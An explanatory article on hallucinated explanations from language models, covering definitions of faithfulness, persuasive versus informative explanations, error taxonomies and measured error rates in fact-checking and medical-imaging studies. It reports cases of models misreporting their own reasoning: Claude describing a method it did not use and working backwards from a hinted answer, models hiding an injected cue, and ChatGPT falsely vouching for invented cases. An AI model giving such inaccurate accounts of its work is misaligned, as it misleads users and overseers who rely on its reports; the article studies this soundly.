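# Hallucinated explanations from language models and how convincing readers find them

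## What a model's explanation is and how it can be hallucinated

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to text. People ask them about subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, and the reply usually includes an answer and reasons for it. Those reasons are the model's explanation, or rationale. Models sometimes state falsehoods in fluent, confident prose, which researchers call hallucination. Most discussion of hallucination concerns false answers, but the reasons can also be false, even when the answer is right. A reader who cannot check the answer may have little besides those reasons to judge it by.

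In *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024) had four openly available models label short texts and explain each label in three sentences, at a reading level set in the prompt, from sixth grade to college. In one of the texts, an online post, the writer told somebody that they did not know what real communism was and called them a nazi. The model OpenChat-3.5 labelled the post "offensive", which matched the reference label. In its explanation for high-school readers, it wrote that the post used derogatory terms like "idiot" and "broken in your head", neither of which appears in the post. In its explanation for college readers, it cited the insult that the post did contain.

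The other text was the question "Is it harmful to eat apple cores with the apple?" The reference answer is no, since cores normally pass through the body undigested and even a bitten one releases too little poison to cause harm. Mistral-0.2, writing for sixth graders, incorrectly chose the label "neutral". It then wrote that apple cores are safe for most people, but warned that allergens from the seeds might cause a reaction in anyone with "gossypiasis", a digestive condition the model had made up.

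### How a model writes its reasons

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It takes all the text so far, computes how probable every possible next token is, adds one of the likely ones, and repeats the process with the longer text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages of training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then train it on instructions paired with good responses, and finally adjust it towards the responses that people prefer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no statement in the first stage is labelled true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language, from which it can learn things that follow patterns, such as spelling, but not arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's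 birthday.

A model that writes one token at a time can still plan ahead. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined the internal workings of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model chose a rhyming word before it began the line of verse ending in that word. But a model produces an explanation by the same procedure as any other text. OpenChat-3.5 produced the word "idiot" in the same way as the word "offensive", and nothing in the procedure forces the reasons to match the calculation behind the answer.

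Explanations differ in which model writes them and when. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) shows the main forms side by side for one exam problem, the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its final answer. DeepSeek R1, whose developers make its traces visible, wrote more than a page on the integral. It introduced a symmetry trick, checked whether the trick was valid, derived it again, integrated by parts and chose the right option, π²/4 − 2. Since each new token depends on the text before it, a trace can influence the answer that follows, but not necessarily in the way its sentences suggest.

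A summary is a shorter version of the trace, usually written by another model. Palod and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini condense R1's trace to under 250 words. Summarizing can introduce new errors, and it did here, though the final answer was unaffected. R1 had noted that the limits of integration are symmetric and that x² cos x is an even function, meaning that it takes the same value at x and −x. GPT-4o-mini wrote instead that the whole integrand is symmetric, which is false because dividing by 1 + eˣ destroys the symmetry.

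A post-hoc explanation is one that a model writes after the answer is fixed, to justify it. Palod and colleagues produced such explanations by giving a third model, DeepSeek V3, the problem and R1's answer and telling it to explain why the answer was correct. The task did not require information about how R1 had reached the answer, and the instruction would have been the same if the answer had been wrong. In a variant, V3 wrote reasons for and against the answer. The explanations of the offensive post and the apple cores are also post-hoc, because the label came before the reasons.

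Most people who use the leading commercial models never see a raw trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer documentation page covering the company's models of late 2026, states that no setting returns one. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newer models show it only on request. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models also states that developers cannot see the reasoning tokens. Readers therefore see a summary, or whatever reasons the model includes in its reply.

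### Checking an explanation against the input, the world and the process

The word "hallucination" comes from pathology and psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there. Huang and colleagues write that researchers on text generation borrowed it for output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, such as an article the program was asked to summarise. Chatbots often answer without a source text, so the term has widened to include factual errors. OpenAI now defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that definition, compares the model to a student who guesses at a hard exam question when unsure.

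Both meanings matter for explanations, because an explanation can be false in relation to different things. One is the input, meaning the question, document or image the model received. An explanation is faithful to the input if it contains only what the input contains or supports. OpenChat-3.5's explanation fails this test, as anyone can check by rereading the post. In a plainer example from the survey by Huang and colleagues, a passage puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but a model asked to summarise it writes that the river rises in mountain ranges.

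An explanation can also be checked against facts about the world. Nothing in the question about apple cores shows that gossypiasis is not a digestive condition, so a reader has to know some medicine or look the word up. A reader who asked because they knew no medicine is unlikely to realize they should check. An explanation is hallucinated if it contradicts the input, invents part of it, or states something false about the world. An answer is hallucinated if it is itself false or unsupported, whatever reasons come with it. Finer classifications exist, but this distinction is enough to separate the two opening cases, because the offensive post got a right answer with a hallucinated explanation and the question about apple cores got a wrong answer.

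The remaining standard for judging an explanation is whether it matches the process that produced the answer. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, they found two calculations running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. Asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. That method is sound and the answer is correct, but the model did not add the numbers that way. Given a harder problem and a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result. On other problems, the stated steps did match the process. When a task required the square root of 0.64, for example, the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, represented inside the model.

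An explanation is faithful to the process if it reports what led the model to its answer. The story about carrying the 1 does not, and this fault should have a separate name from false statements about the world, even though the model is part of the world, because detecting it takes quite different methods. No textbook describes what happened inside Claude. In 2025, Anthropic's method took a few hours of human work for a prompt of some tens of words, and even then it captured only a fraction of the computation. An ordinary reader can check an explanation against the input with some patience and against the world with a good reference book, but cannot check it against the process.

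### Persuasive and informative explanations

An explanation may affect whether readers accept an answer even when they can't check anything, and it can do so in two ways. An explanation is persuasive if it makes readers more likely to accept the answer it supports. It is informative if it widens the gap between how often readers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Based on their results, Palod and colleagues call traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative".

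To illustrate the difference, suppose an AI gives 20 answers, 10 right and 10 wrong. Readers who see only the answers accept 6 right ones and 5 wrong ones. A second group also sees explanations in style A and accepts 8 right answers and 7 wrong ones. A third group sees explanations in style B instead and accepts 8 right answers and 3 wrong ones.

| What readers see | Right answers accepted (of 10) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Misjudgement rate | False trust |
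|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6 | 5 | 50% | 5/11 = 45% |
| Answer and explanation A | 8 | 7 | 70% | 7/15 = 47% |
| Answer and explanation B | 8 | 3 | 30% | 3/11 = 27% |

Style A only persuades readers. They accept two more right answers and two more wrong ones than readers given no explanation, so the gap between the two stays at one answer in ten. They also make the same number of correct decisions (right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected), 11 out of 20. Style B informs readers, who accept 11 answers in all, no more than the first group did, but are much better at choosing which to accept and decide correctly 15 times out of 20.

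The last two columns hold measures that Palod and colleagues use. The misjudgement rate is the share of wrong answers that readers accept as right, and false trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. From the first row to the second, the misjudgement rate rises by 20 points but false trust hardly changes, because readers accept equal numbers of extra wrong and extra right answers. Someone who looked only at false trust would conclude that style A was nearly harmless.

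False trust also depends on something that has nothing to do with the reader, namely how often the AI is right. Write *p* for the share of the AI's answers that are right, *a* for the share of right answers that readers accept, and *m* for the misjudgement rate. Then

false trust = (1 − *p*)*m* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*m*)

Keep the readers of style A exactly as credulous as before, but let the AI be right 90 times in 100. They now accept 72 of the 90 right answers and 7 of the 10 wrong ones, and false trust falls from 47% to 7/79, or about 9%. Now give the more discerning readers of style B an AI that is right only 20 times in 100. They accept 16 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so their false trust is 60%. The better judges have by far the worse score. (Real readers might well grow warier of an AI that kept failing, which the sum ignores.)

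Palod and colleagues note that when an AI is nearly perfect, false trust is rare even among people who accept every answer. They therefore fixed the AI's accuracy at 50%, showing each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. For the same reason, two studies' figures for false trust are comparable only if the AI was right equally often in both.

An explanation can persuade or inform readers without being true. To persuade, it only has to be plausible, meaning that it seems believable to a reader. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), a study in which AI models judge answers about images in place of readers, bases plausibility on how an explanation reads, whether or not its claims match the image. Its 180 test answers include 96 wrong and 84 right ones, which makes it possible to tell whether the judges are accepting more answers in general or getting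 better at spotting errors. A false explanation can even inform readers if they recognize that it is false and the answer is also wrong. With the offensive post, however, a careful reader who noticed that nobody had written "idiot" might reject the correct label along with the false explanation.

A reader who rejects a wrong answer usually also needs to find the right one. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measure error recovery, the share of wrong AI answers that readers reject and replace with the right one. In the invented example, readers of style B accept 3 of the 10 wrong answers and reject the other 7. If they then find the right answer for 4 of those 7, their error recovery is 40%. In the other 3 cases, they choose another wrong answer or have no answer. Error recovery can be measured only when participants choose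 an answer themselves, as they did for Cohen and colleagues, who set the AI's accuracy at 60%. Palod's participants only marked each answer correct or incorrect, so it is unknown whether those who marked an answer incorrect could have found the right one.

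## Kinds of error in an explanation, and how they differ from a wrong answer

Any count of hallucinated explanations depends on the definition of an error. Existing classifications come from several research fields, and some terms mean different things in different fields.

### Errors against the source and errors against the facts

Most of these classifications come from work on programs that summarise documents. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had four such programs condense 500 BBC news articles into one sentence each. Three trained annotators compared every summary with its article and marked any words that the article did not support. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One program called Khan a "former London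 mayor". Maynez and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination, because it misuses material from the article. Another program renamed the candidate Nigel Goldsmith, which is an extrinsic hallucination, because the name "Nigel" is not in the article.

An extrinsic hallucination can be true. A fifth program, which the researchers left out of the count because it performed poorly, dated the election to 2016, which is correct although the article gives no year. If true additions count as hallucinations, 73 to 79% of the four programs' summaries contained one. So did 77% of the summaries written by BBC journalists, who often put true background into an opening sentence. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true. They had annotators look up the programs' additions and found that, even for the best program, more than 90% were false.

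Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, whether or not it is true. Usage has drifted since then. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with the training data or with reality, so a correct statement is not a hallucination merely because the source doesn't mention it.

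A rule against unsupported additions would be useless for classifying explanations, because it would reject good ones as well as bad ones. Any explanation of why apple cores are harmless, for example, has to mention facts that the question does not contain. Explanations have to be classified by whether the facts they add are true.

Huang and colleagues rearranged the scheme for chatbots, whose errors are mostly factual. A factuality hallucination conflicts with the facts or has no basis in them. For example, a model writes that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, or that the construction of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, from a text the user supplied, or from the model's earlier statements. For example, a model told to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish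 answers the question instead, or a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8 but then gives x = 3.

Under this scheme, the insult that OpenChat-3.5 read into the offensive post is a faithfulness hallucination, and the digestive disease in the answer about apple cores is a factuality hallucination. Either kind makes an explanation hallucinated, and so does the error in the equation, because half of 8 is not 3. The missing translation is a different fault, because the model ignored an instruction but said nothing false.

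### Two meanings of "faithful"

Huang and colleagues use "faithful" much as Maynez and colleagues did, mainly to describe text that keeps to what the user supplied. Researchers who study why models produce particular outputs use the word differently. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people.

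An explanation can be faithful to the input but not to the model's own reasoning, or the reverse. When Claude said that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, it did not misstate the question, but it misreported its own calculation. Now suppose a model misreads 2019 in the vaccine article as 2021, answers accordingly, and explains that it relied on the date 2021 in the article. Its explanation correctly reports what led to the answer, even though it misstates the date in the article.

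The two senses of faithfulness also need different evaluation methods. Maynez and colleagues could ask human annotators whether a summary was faithful because the annotators could check it against the article. Jacovi and Goldberg say human judgement should play no part in evaluating whether an explanation matches the model's process. People who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so human ratings can only measure plausibility.

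An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing and therefore decide better, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the program reached its answer.

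Tests that leave out human raters have a different weakness. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that existing ones only check whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. A model may pass just because nobody has yet found a rewording that makes its outputs inconsistent. A thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still calls validating such tests an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will ever match the model's process perfectly, because every explanation simplifies, and they ask for measures of how close the match is.

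Surveys reflect the double meaning. Huang and colleagues make unfaithfulness one of the two main kinds of hallucination, whereas *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucination and the faithfulness of reasoning as separate topics. A report that 12% of a model's explanations were "unfaithful" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing what the researchers compared them with. Each use of the word should specify whether it means faithful to the input or to the process.

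### Misleading explanations and faulty steps

*Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) applies both kinds of standard to programs that recommend things such as films. It calls an explanation misleading if it is both inaccurate and persuasive. An accurate explanation must be factual (free of falsehoods) and faithful (it fits the recommendation and gives real insight into how the program works).

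Maes and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical recommendations of *The Bourne Identity*. One program picks films that users with similar tastes have liked. It explains that the film is an action movie about a spy, like the user's favourites, James Bond and *Mission: Impossible*. That is true of the film, but the program chose it because fans of those films had liked it. The other program compares the content of films. It recommends *The Bourne Identity* to someone who liked *Casino Royale* "because it is also in Paris", but *Casino Royale* does not take place there. They list this as a factual error. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the same example as misidentifying what drove the recommendation, so the reason is false about both the film and the process.

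Under this scheme, researchers can establish that an explanation is inaccurate before they find out whether anyone believes it. Maes and colleagues propose measuring persuasion by how much the explanation changes users' acceptance of the recommendation.

A solution to a mathematical problem has many steps, any of which can be wrong. *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) classifies the errors in individual steps into six kinds.

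| Kind of error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | The user gives away 2 of 5 apples, but the model subtracts 3 | Reread the question |
| Instruction inconsistency | The user wants a fraction, but the model writes 0.25 | Reread the question |
| Logical inconsistency | The model says a week has 7 days, then multiplies 24 hours by 6 | Compare the steps |
| Calculation error | 2 × (4 + 3) = 16 | Do the sum |
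| Factual inconsistency | The capital of Australia is Sydney | Look it up |
| Fabrication | Atlantis has about 1.2 million inhabitants | Look it up and find no such place |

Li and colleagues group the first three as intrinsic and the last three as extrinsic. This stretches those terms again, because simple mental arithmetic now counts as something that needs outside verification. The labels also overlap. Huang and colleagues classify the step from 2x = 8 to x = 3 as a logical inconsistency, but it fits Li's description of a calculation error equally well. Other schemes add faults that involve no falsehood. *CANDY* (2025), a study of fact-checking in Chinese, has a category for reasoning that is too general or too cautious to help. Two studies may therefore disagree about how common an error is only because they drew the categories differently.

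### The right answer for a false reason

One problem that Li and colleagues used is to find the surface area of a rectangular box with a volume of 385 and edges of prime length. Since 385 = 5 × 7 × 11, the faces have areas of 35, 77 and 55. There are two of each, so the surface area is 2 × (35 + 77 + 55) = 334.

The table shows the four combinations of a right or wrong answer with a sound or faulty explanation. The upper right cell contains an abridged solution written by a model, and the other three contain examples constructed for comparison.

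| | Every reason given is true | At least one reason is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The edges are 5, 7 and 11. The faces measure 35, 77 and 55, with two of each. The area is 334. | 2 × 5 × 7 = 74, and 74 + 154 + 110 = 338. The area is 334. |
| **Wrong answer** | The edges are 5, 7 and 11. The faces measure 35, 77 and 55, with two of each. The area is 167. | 2 × 5 × 7 = 74, and 74 + 154 + 110 = 338. The area is 338. |

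In the lower right cell, a false reason leads to a false answer. 2 × 5 × 7 is 70, not 74, and the extra 4 carries through to the total. Anyone with the answer key will notice the wrong total and can trace it back to the multiplication.

In the lower left cell, all the reasons are true and the answer is still wrong, because the model did not count each face twice. The explanation is not hallucinated, but it does not support the answer. In mathematics, true reasons given for a wrong answer always fail to support it, because true premises and valid steps never lead to a false result. Outside mathematics, good reasons can support a wrong answer. A doctor may correctly cite a patient's symptoms and infer the most likely disease, but the patient may have a rarer one.

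The upper right cell is the troublesome one. The model started with a total of 338, rewrote the sum so that it came to 506, and then gave 334. *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors* (2025), a clinical study, uses the term "restoration error" for reasoning that goes wrong and then comes right without acknowledging the mistake. It classes this as unfaithfulness because the response does not show how the model got from the mistake to the answer. But the solution is also hallucinated in the ordinary sense, since 2 × 5 × 7 is 70, not 74.

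Checking only the answer gives this solution full marks. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) likewise notes that when programs match patients to medical trials, incorrect explanations for correct predictions tend to go unreported unless someone evaluates those explanations too. Even checking each step can fail. Li and colleagues trained a detector to score the steps of a solution, with low scores marking likely errors. They present this case as a success because the detector gave the rewritten sum 0.07, but it gave the step with 74 and 338 a score of 0.87.

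Researchers in other fields have also found correct answers with faulty explanations. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) classifies errors in legal reasoning and includes a category called "Right Conclusion from False Premise(s)". In *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (2025), models judged whether a text came from a human or an AI and explained their judgements, and people examined the explanations. Some explanations of correct judgements were wrong, often because they cited vague or irrelevant features of the text. Hallucinations were more common when the judgement was wrong.

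A false reason can do harm even when the answer is right, because the reader may use the reason again. Suppose a model correctly answers that swallowing an apple core is safe, but wrongly explains that the seeds contain no poison. A reader who believes the explanation may think it safe to eat a cupful of ground seeds. A moderator who relied on OpenChat's explanation of the offensive post could apply the correct label but tell the writer that the post contained a word that wasn't in it.

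### Why explanations are harder to mark than answers

"334" is a single claim, but the reasons for it contain several, and the more there are, the likelier it is that one of them is false. If each claim has a probability *e* of being false, independently of the others, the probability that an explanation with *n* claims contains at least one falsehood is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* at 5%, this comes to 14% for three claims, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. These figures are only a rough guide because real errors are not independent, and one mistake often leads to another. A model that writes longer explanations can have a higher rate of hallucinated explanations even if each claim is just as likely to be correct. Rates are comparable only if the researchers counted the same unit and the explanations were similar in length. Maynez and colleagues, for instance, counted a whole summary as hallucinated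 if all three annotators marked even one word of it.

Counting errors also gives a harmless slip the same weight as an error on which the argument depends. If a model gets the date of a court case wrong but describes the ruling correctly, its explanation is hallucinated but may still support the answer. An explanation that relies on an invented ruling gives the answer no support.

A marker can often check an answer against a key, and can check a summary against the original article. An explanation has no single text to check it against, because a right answer may have several good explanations. One person finds the surface area of a box by adding three faces and doubling, and another by adding all six faces. A marker who compared the second solution word for word with the first would mark correct steps as errors. Some explanations also contain claims about the model itself, such as "I chose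 this option because of the patient's age". The patient's record can confirm the age, but not that the age influenced the choice.

### When plausibility is part of the definition

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can*, propose an automatic rule for finding hallucinated explanations. A program gives each explanation a plausibility score, *P*, and a faithfulness score, *F*, and the explanation counts as hallucinated only if

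*P* ≥ 4 and *F* ≤ 2

They applied it to 999 explanations by Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and found that 0.5% were hallucinated.

They require both conditions because convincing explanations with wrong reasoning are the most dangerous. That makes sense for flagging risks, but using the rule to find out whether people believe false explanations is circular, because it excludes every false explanation that is implausible. Suppose 40 of 100 explanations are false, and readers find 10 of those 40 plausible. The rule would count 10 hallucinated explanations, all of them plausible. A useful measure would compare the share of false explanations that readers believed, 10 out of 40, with the share of true ones. If they found 45 of the 60 true explanations plausible, they believed 75% of the true ones and 25% of the false ones, which is rather good judgement.

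Looser definitions have the same problem. OpenAI's phrase "plausible but false statements" describes the errors that cause the most trouble, but a researcher who applied it literally could never count an implausible error as a hallucination. If a hallucinated explanation is defined only by its falsehood, researchers can still test whether readers find it plausible.

Another defect is that neither score measures the property it is named after. *P* is computed from the text, not from readers' judgments. It starts at 1 and gains a point for each of five features, including a length of at least ten tokens, a length of at least twenty, and two or more markers such as "first" and "second". *F* is also computed from the text, without examining the model's internal workings or checking any facts. It starts at 1 and gains a point for each of four conditions: enough of the question's keywords recur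 in the explanation, the explanation contains the predicted answer, consecutive steps share enough words, and a word such as "because" or "therefore" appears. An explanation consisting entirely of falsehoods could score 5 out of 5. Sahoo and colleagues report that the components agreed well with human annotations of 200 explanations, but those annotations recorded perceived faithfulness, and by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, what people perceive is plausibility.

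Both scores also rise when an explanation reuses words from the question and from neighbouring sentences. This makes it harder for an explanation to score high on one and low on the other, which may partly explain the low rate. Sahoo and colleagues also say that hallucinated reasoning becomes more common as questions grow more complex, but 0.5% of 999 is about five explanations, far too few to support a trend.

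### Whether a model can explain itself

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the text a model produces to justify an answer should not be called an explanation. When a user asks for a justification, the model runs again and predicts more text. It has no record of the weights and internal values that produced the answer, so Sarkar concludes that the new text cannot report them. Asking for the answer and the reasons in a single prompt does not help, because the reasons are still predicted text. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the thing they explain.

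Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT, which answered that the case was real and that legal databases contained it. The lawyer treated this answer as a check on the earlier output, but ChatGPT had generated both in the same way.

An explanation produced in a second run could still match the original process, because the model has the same question and the same weights. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether models draw on the original cause of an answer when they explain it. The test added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three small open models, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it,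 three of the four models tested credited the expert in 1.8% of items or fewer, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

The explanations therefore almost always left out a powerful cause. But a model might use information while explaining itself and never mention it, so Eftekharizadeh also intervened on the models' internal states. In the most striking case, changing the internal pattern that represented the expert's choice had a clear effect as the model began its explanation. However, the same procedure fitted to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect was not specific to the expert. One model passed a test of this kind, though the interventions it compared differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the models' access to the cause is not established, but does not claim that they lack it. Sarkar's "cannot" is thus stronger than the evidence supports, although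 users still have little reason to trust a model's account of why it gave an answer.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that when a model explains a person's decision, a correct prediction and a believable rationale do not together make a true explanation. A model may correctly predict which gamble somebody will take and add that the person hates losses. Another program could be given the predicted choice and write an equally believable story about it, without any information about the person's reasons. Before crediting a model with an explanation, researchers would have to say exactly what the explanation is supposed to identify and then test that, for example by reframing the gains and losses and seeing whether the choice changes as the explanation implies. Wang writes about human decisions, but the same problem applies to a model's account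 of its own answer, since a convincing account may have been written from the answer alone.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) offers a good reply to the sceptics. It argues that "why did you say that?" is not usually a request for a description of the mechanism. People cannot observe the workings of their own brains either, and they answer with reasons, which others can judge to be correct or incorrect. Wang accepts that people often rationalise, and concludes that we should treat models' explanations as psychologists treat verbal reports, without taking them at face value.

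The two sides are closer on the value of a justification than Sarkar's title suggests. Sarkar grants that people rarely explain themselves in terms of neurons, and that someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, not how the model came up with it. Sarkar would let models give arguments for and against their answers, with a notice that these arguments do not explain how the models produced the answers.

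Whether that is enough depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants the surface area of a box can check the multiplication, and it doesn't matter whether the model multiplied in that order. But in an example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying reasons produced it. If the prediction was based on the defendant's postcode, a justification that cited previous convictions could be true in every detail and still hide what the judge most needed to know.

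Even where a justification would be enough, somebody has to check it. The lawyers could have searched a legal database for the cases. A reader who lacks such a source, or does not use it, can judge the explanation only by how convincing it sounds.

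## How often checked explanations turn out to be wrong

### Explanations checked against a text

An explanation is easiest to check when a short passage contains everything needed for the answer. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) used such passages to test four language models, all long since replaced. One set contained 250 artificial puzzles. For example, a passage states that Danielle is a student, that Mary hangs out with Danielle, and six similar facts. The question is who hangs out with a student. A good explanation consists of two sentences from the passage, so a program could check the models' explanations.

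Ye and Durrett checked whether each explanation was true to the passage and whether it supported the answer. An explanation can fail one test and pass the other. In a second set, with longer paragraphs, one question was about a Japanese comic whose chapters filled 24 volumes. The model InstructGPT gave the number as 64, which was the text's figure for a different comic. Another question asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. InstructGPT correctly gave their birth years as 1835 for Atzerodt and 1808 for Johnson, but answered that Atzerodt was older.

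On the puzzles, all four models' explanations supported the answer more often, but were true to the passage less often, when they came after the answer. When InstructGPT answered first, 48% of its explanations were untrue to the passage and 95% supported the answer, compared with 27% and 65% when it explained first. Even the best model, text-davinci-002, misstated the passage in 17% of the explanations it gave after answering. On the longer paragraphs, however, which Ye and Durrett checked by hand, InstructGPT did worse on both measures when it answered first.

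Their percentages imply that, on the puzzles, when InstructGPT gave the answer first, it gave untrue explanations with 17 of its 137 right answers (12%) and 104 of its 113 wrong ones (92%). On the longer paragraphs, when it gave the explanation first, the explanation was untrue for 3 of 155 right answers (2%) and 48 of 95 wrong ones (51%).

An untrue explanation was therefore a strong sign of a wrong answer, so Ye and Durrett used explanations to filter InstructGPT's answers. For each puzzle, a program went through the model's five most likely answers until it found one with a true explanation. Accuracy rose from 52% to 75%. The method worked because the program had the passage and could check every sentence of the explanation against it.

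### Explanations checked against evidence about the world

Fact-checking is harder, because the model has to supply facts missing from the claim. For *CANDY*, eleven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, each judged 2,000 Chinese news claims and gave reasons. Ten master's students in computer science then checked the 22,000 explanations. Two of them compared each explanation with evidence from established fact-checking sites, and a third settled disagreements. They found faults in 4,891 explanations, or 22%.

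One claim was that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. A model's output supported this, citing a police report and adding that the local government had confirmed the number of victims. But the police had investigated and found that no such case existed.

| Fault in the explanation | With a right verdict | With a wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents facts or evidence | 132 | 1,571 | 1,703 |
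| Gets real facts wrong | 71 | 1,269 | 1,340 |
| Reasons too broadly | 58 | 658 | 716 |
| Is too cautious to help | 27 | 424 | 451 |
| Misreads the claim | 68 | 294 | 362 |
| Contradicts itself | 72 | 242 | 314 |
| Ignores the instructions | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **All faults** | **428** | **4,463** | **4,891** |

Of the explanations checked, 3,719 (17%) contain invented facts, factual errors, misreadings of the claim or self-contradictions. These errors all involve a falsehood, so the explanations count as hallucinated. Some other faults, such as excessive caution, need not involve one.

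The true rate may be higher. The evidence for a claim averaged about 64 tokens, while the faulty explanations averaged 208. The students could easily catch an explanation that contradicted the evidence, but they might have missed an invented detail on a side issue.

Of the faulty explanations, 91% came with a wrong verdict. The paper once describes this as the share of wrong verdicts that had faulty explanations, which is a different quantity. The models in the study typically judged about 70% of claims correctly. At that rate, about 15,400 of the 22,000 verdicts were right, and 428 of those, less than 3%, had faulty explanations. Faulty explanations probably tend to accompany wrong verdicts because a verdict of true or false almost restates the reasons for it. A model that confirms a massacre that never happened has to invent support for it, while a model that rejects the story does not.

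### Medical images

A model can misdescribe much more in an image, and the answer may depend on only a small part of it. In *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 207 multiple-choice questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images. They told it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer. A physician from the relevant specialty graded each part, with access to the journal's answer and explanation.

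GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, about as many as physicians working without reference material (77.8%). But for 35.5% of its right answers, at least one part of the explanation was faulty. The image description was faulty for 27.2% of right answers, the reasoning for 12.4% and the medical knowledge for 8.9%. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognize that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, had the same cause. In another, it reached the right diagnosis but gave no sound reason for ruling out a similar eye condition. That explanation is incomplete rather than false, so the 35.5% includes some explanations that were not hallucinated.

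Newer models make the same kind of mistake, though the best make it less often. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 94 image questions from the 2025 examination. Two radiologists rated each description of the images from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. When a description's average rating was 2.5 or lower, they also agreed on its main fault, such as missing a lesion or describing one that was not there.

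| Model | Right answers (of 94) | Poor image descriptions | Of these, mainly an invented lesion | Right answers with poor descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 35 | 15 | at least 11 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 34 | 10 | at least 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 27 | 15 | at least 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 13 | 7 | at least 2 |

The last column follows by subtraction. GPT-5.1 gave 34 poor descriptions but only 19 wrong answers, so at least 15 of the poor descriptions came with right answers. On a question about an ovarian cyst, all four models chose the right diagnosis, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule that made the case difficult, and GPT-5.1 put the cyst on the wrong side of the body. These two models hardly needed the images. Given only the text of the questions, GPT-5.1 got 73 right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 76.

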